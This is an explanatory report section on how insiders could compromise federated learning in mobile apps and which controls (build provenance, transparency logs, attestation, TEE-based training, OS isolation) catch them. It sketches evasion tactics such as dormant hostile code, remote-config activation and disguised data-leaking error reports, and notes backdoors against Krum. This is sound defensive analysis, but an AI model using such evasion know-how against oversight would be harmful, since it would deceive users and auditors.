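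Reviewing source code doesn't protect the step that turns it into an app. Engineers often control features through build settings, and a release manager could compile the approved code with the noise turned off. A signed build record, which SLSA calls provenance, lists the source code, steps and settings that produced a program. At SLSA's higher build levels, the build platform creates and signs the record itself, so the person who started the build can't falsify it. The record would show the unexpected setting, but it would prevent the release only if another system checked it first.

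The build platform then becomes a target. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders broke into the software company's build platform and inserted malicious code during each build, so reviewers could have read every line of the source without finding it.

### Dividing the work, and watching the people who do it

Because phones rely on the developer's signature, anyone with a copy of the signing key can produce an update that phones accept as genuine, even without access to the company's code or build platform. *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection* (2026) found 252 preinstalled apps, on devices from seven manufacturers, signed with 13 compromised keys. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the key in a separate service that signs only builds with a valid record, so that no engineer holds the key.

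NIST's catalogue of security controls recommends dividing duties so that abuse requires collusion. It also advises against letting the people who manage access manage the audit logs, since they could grant themselves a permission and erase the evidence. In federated learning, different people should therefore control the client code, the training server, the signing key and the accounts that give access to all three. This separation matters more here than in most apps because it keeps an engineer who gets hostile code onto phones from also choosing the cohort.

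To manage insider risk, CISA advises organisations to form a threat-management team from several departments, because a manager may know about a grievance while security staff see only unusual logins. CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends dealing with workplace conflicts early and removing access promptly when someone leaves. Davis Lu and the ByteDance intern each reportedly had a workplace grievance. Removing access would not have stopped Lu's kill switch, so a company that dismisses an engineer also needs to review what that engineer recently added to the code.

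In a 2012 study of fraud at US financial firms, CERT found that insiders' schemes ran for an average of about 32 months before anyone detected them. That average leaves out insiders who haven't been caught. Sabotage that crashes servers is discovered much sooner, but a quietly poisoned model is probably more like fraud, since the insider benefits when the system keeps running normally. Google trained its English keyboard model in three weeks, so an insider could finish an attack long before an investigation began.

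Detection may also depend on luck. In 2024, a trusted maintainer of XZ, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, released versions containing a backdoor. The maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, had contributed to the project for about two years. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor roughly five weeks after its release while investigating why remote logins had become about half a second slower. If the backdoor had run faster, it might have spread much further.

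### What outsiders can check

Internal reviews and build records do little for users who don't trust the company. Reproducible builds let outsiders check for themselves that the program in use came from the published source. According to *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of software for TEEs, compiling that source must produce a program that is bit-for-bit identical to the one in use. Even a timestamp added during the build can make the two differ.

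Reproducibility would have exposed part of the XZ attack, because the released package contained a build script that was missing from the project's public source repository. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) proposes combining reproducible builds with a transparency log. Each log entry would contain the program's hash and identify the exact version of the source code, so anyone could rebuild the program and compare the hashes. If someone stole the signing key and distributed another version, the log would help the maintainer notice.

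Most commercial apps are closed-source, so outsiders cannot rebuild them, but a log can still show whether everyone receives the same program. Google has logged the operating-system images for its Pixel phones since October 2021, and in May 2026 it began logging its own Android apps too (The Hacker News, 2026). Google says it did not intend to release any app that carries its signature, came out after 1 May 2026 and is missing from the log.

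The ledger directly addresses insiders who ship unauthorized builds. CERT.UG, Uganda's national cybersecurity response team, warns in *Google Android Binary Transparency Expanded to All Production Apps* that an insider's build may have a valid signature but no log entry. Android Authority similarly describes the Pixel log as a way to tell an official release from one that a disgruntled developer backdoored and signed. *Binaries Under Doormats*, a post by davek, a Google author, says that independent witnesses monitor the log, which makes it harder for Google to show different versions of it to different people.

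Google says that any attempt to deploy a "one-off" version will be detectable, but somebody still has to look. Suppose one phone owner in 10,000 compares their apps with the ledger. If an insider sends an unlogged build to N phones, the chance that at least one of those owners checks is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᴺ

If each targeted phone independently has a 0.01% chance of checking the ledger, the chance that at least one checks is 0.01% for a single target, 63% for 10,000 phones and almost 100% for 100,000. The ledger therefore deters mass attacks much better than attacks on one person, unless phones check it automatically using software the insider can't change.

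The ledger covers Google's own production apps, according to Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*. It does not help users of a small company's keyboard. For a Google app, it shows that Google released the app, but not that the app is safe. A hostile change that passed review would appear in the ledger like any other release.

### Device attestation and staged releases

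Server operators need to know whether an update came from a real copy of the app. Google's Play Integrity service gives them evidence about the phone and the app. According to Android Developers' *Integrity verdicts*, a positive device verdict means that the app is running on a genuine, certified Android device. On Android 13 and later, the phone's hardware also proves that it started a certified operating system. A positive app verdict means that the app and its certificate match a version that Google Play distributes. With Apple's App Attest, the phone creates a key in secure hardware, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app.

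These checks make it much harder to create fake clients cheaply. An ordinary emulator fails the device check, and a modified app does not match Google Play's records. An attacker may need real phones again, with the hardware costs that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe. Someone who buys phones, installs the genuine app and types nonsense into it still passes both checks, but can poison only the data.

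If an insider's malicious change reaches Google Play in a release signed by the company, every phone that installs that release also gets a positive attestation verdict, because it is the version that Google Play distributes. Attestation can even help the insider by keeping rival attackers and independent researchers with modified apps out of the training.

A malicious server operator can ignore the verdicts and could use a related feature, device recall, to find a target. Device recall, which is still in beta, lets a developer store three yes-or-no values for a phone and read them later, even after the user reinstalls the app. An honest server could use one of these values to keep a reinstalled app from letting a phone join more often. An insider who had identified a target's phone, for example when its owner signed in, could set one of the values and use it to recognise the phone when it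 next checked in for training.

Play Integrity also reports which version of the app is running, and an honest server can use this to monitor a staged release. Suppose honest phones change a parameter by −0.10 on average, and a hostile release that has reached 1% of phones sends +0.20. The overall average is

0.99 × (−0.10) + 0.01 × 0.20 = −0.097

Nobody would notice this difference. If the server added up the updates from the old and new versions separately, it would get −0.10 for one group and +0.20 for the other. It could do this under secure aggregation, as long as each group was large enough to hide any individual.

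During a staged release, comparing phones on the new version with phones on the old one works best against an impatient attacker. The hostile code could stay inactive until a certain date, or until no phones with the old version remained for comparison. A more careful attacker could keep the difference as small as the normal variation between phone models. Staged releases are therefore better at catching mistakes than sabotage, but they do limit how many phones a hostile release reaches if someone notices in time.

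### Attesting the training code itself

Ordinary attestation identifies the app at the time of the check, but an attacker might still hijack the program while it trains. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system built to detect this. The developer adds instructions to the training code that report each important step to a recorder inside the client's TEE. The recorder tracks the order in which functions run and watches the data, settings, gradients and model weights for unexpected changes. After training, the recorder signs the record, the update and a fresh number from the server, which prevents the client from reusing an old report. The server discards the update if the record does not match what the training code should have done.

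The researchers simulated 100 clients and tested attacks that either redirected the program to hostile code or replaced honest values in memory. The backdoors worked at least 97.8% of the time with Krum but never with Sentinel, because its server rejected every altered run. On Raspberry Pi computers, recording made training about 9 to 20% slower and increased memory use by less than 1%. The server took at most about 6 milliseconds to check a report.

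Sentinel assumes that the "task owner", who writes the training code and defines its expected behaviour, is trustworthy, but an app insider may hold that job. If the owner's code discards the noise, that counts as expected behaviour, and the TEE will sign a report showing no deviation. Sentinel also makes the training data read-only once the program has loaded it, but this would not reveal that someone had falsified the data earlier.

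The design would be more useful against insiders if someone else defined the expected behaviour. A server could accept only reports that match training code an outside auditor has read and built. An altered release would then fail the check even with a valid signature. This would still require an honest server and a phone maker willing to put the recorder in its TEE, since ordinary apps can't install software there.

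### Moving training into the operating system

A phone's operating system could also run the training software itself, taking it out of the app developer's control. Google did this for some Android features with the Private Compute Core, an isolated part of the system described in *Private Compute Core Architecture* (Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues, 2022). The Core hosts features that need sensitive data, such as Live Caption, which transcribes any audio playing on the phone.

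Since Android 12, features inside the core have had no permission to use the internet. They must send and receive data through Private Compute Services, a separate open-source program that offers only federated learning and analytics, private lookups, and downloads of approved models. For federated learning, it combines results with secure aggregation. Android also limits which other programs a feature can communicate with. An engineer who wrote a hostile captioning feature could read the captions but could not upload them directly to a private server.

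Smart Reply shows how careful this isolation has to be. It reads the conversation on the screen and suggests replies inside the keyboard. Android draws the suggestions so that the keyboard can't read them, but the keyboard can still tell how many there are. If the list got shorter with each letter the user typed, a hostile keyboard could use the count to guess the hidden text, so Smart Reply stops filtering suggestions after a few keystrokes.

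The core still contains code that outsiders can't read, because its features can be closed source. Google can also update these features separately from the operating system. For Smart Reply's analytics, the open-source code documents the policy on how the feature may use data, but closed-source code inside the core enforces it. An insider who works on that closed-source code could break the policy without changing its public version, though the data would still have to leave through one of the permitted functions.

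Apple also uses federated learning for Siri and its QuickType keyboard. According to Eichner and colleagues, Apple encrypts updates with temporary keys and adds differential privacy as it combines them, but had not published the source code for either the phone software or the server. Outsiders therefore have less to inspect than with Private Compute Services.

With this approach, users trust one platform company instead of many app developers. That is usually a good trade when the developer is small and unknown, because Apple and Google have more reviewers, stricter release controls and more to lose. But an insider at the platform could reach every app that relies on the shared training software. The isolation also can't protect text that an app handles itself, so a keyboard with its own internet access can send out whatever its user types, even if the operating system runs the training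 safely.

### One attack at two companies

Suppose a developer at a large platform company wants to collect what people type on the company's keyboard app. The company requires a second reviewer, builds the app on a protected platform and gives the signing key to another team. A separate group runs the training server inside TEEs. Now suppose the owner of a small keyboard app with 200,000 users wants to collect the same data. The owner writes, signs and releases the app alone, and pays an outside service to run the training.

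The table shows what each control does against these two people, and against the large company if its leadership orders the attack.

| Control | Lone developer at the platform | Owner of the small app | Platform company itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-person review | Stops obvious changes | Absent | Reviewers can be told to approve |
| Separate teams and keys | Blocks access to signing and the server | Keeps the owner off the service's server | Little, if staff obey |
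| Signed build records | Expose a build that bypassed review | Little use, as the owner controls the source | Little use, for the same reason |
| Public log of releases | Exposes an unlogged build | Absent unless the owner joins one | Exposes secret builds for a few users, if someone checks |
| Device attestation | Passes an official release | Passes an official release | Passes an official release |
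| Isolated training in the operating system | Limits what the training feature can send | Protects only data the app can't already read | None if the company controls the isolation too |
| Attested training server | Protects data sent to it, not copies sent elsewhere | Depends on the service | Still limits the server, if the chips hold up and outsiders read the log |

The platform developer's best remaining option is a disguised code change. Changing the keyboard code can no longer reduce the noise, because the program inside the TEE adds it. The developer might instead write an error report that includes the last few words typed. If the reviewer missed it, the change would reach users with a valid signature, a correct build record and an entry in the public ledger. The company could still catch it later by monitoring what the app sends, and the version history would show who wrote it, so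 the developer would have to defend it as a mistake.

The small app's owner can upload users' text without hiding the code that does it, because nobody else reads the code and the app already has both the text and an internet connection. App-store reviewers might notice an unexplained upload, but if the app is a keyboard that offers cloud backup, the owner can say the upload is part of that feature. The training service could run a flawless attested server and still leave these users unprotected.

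An app's owner controls all of that app's clients and can therefore ruin its model, whatever aggregation rule the federated learning service applies. The service can do more to protect users of other apps. If it trains a shared model across many apps with 20 million users in total, an owner who controls 200,000 phones has only 1% of the clients, and the server can cap their influence with norm bounding. The service should also draw cohorts from the whole population, because a cohort drawn from that owner's app alone would belong entirely to the owner.

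When the platform company is the attacker, its internal controls stop working because the people who enforce them answer to the people giving the orders. SLSA explicitly excludes organisations that deliberately produce malicious software. It suggests that users look for open-source code with many active readers, or for companies with strong legal and reputational reasons to behave. Employees may also refuse orders or talk to the press, as the Pinduoduo employee did.

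A public log of builds makes it riskier for the company to send a hostile build to only a few people. But the company could release one build to everyone and use remote settings to activate hostile code on selected phones. The log would contain that build but not necessarily the settings, and if the app is closed-source, someone would have to reverse-engineer it to find the hostile code.
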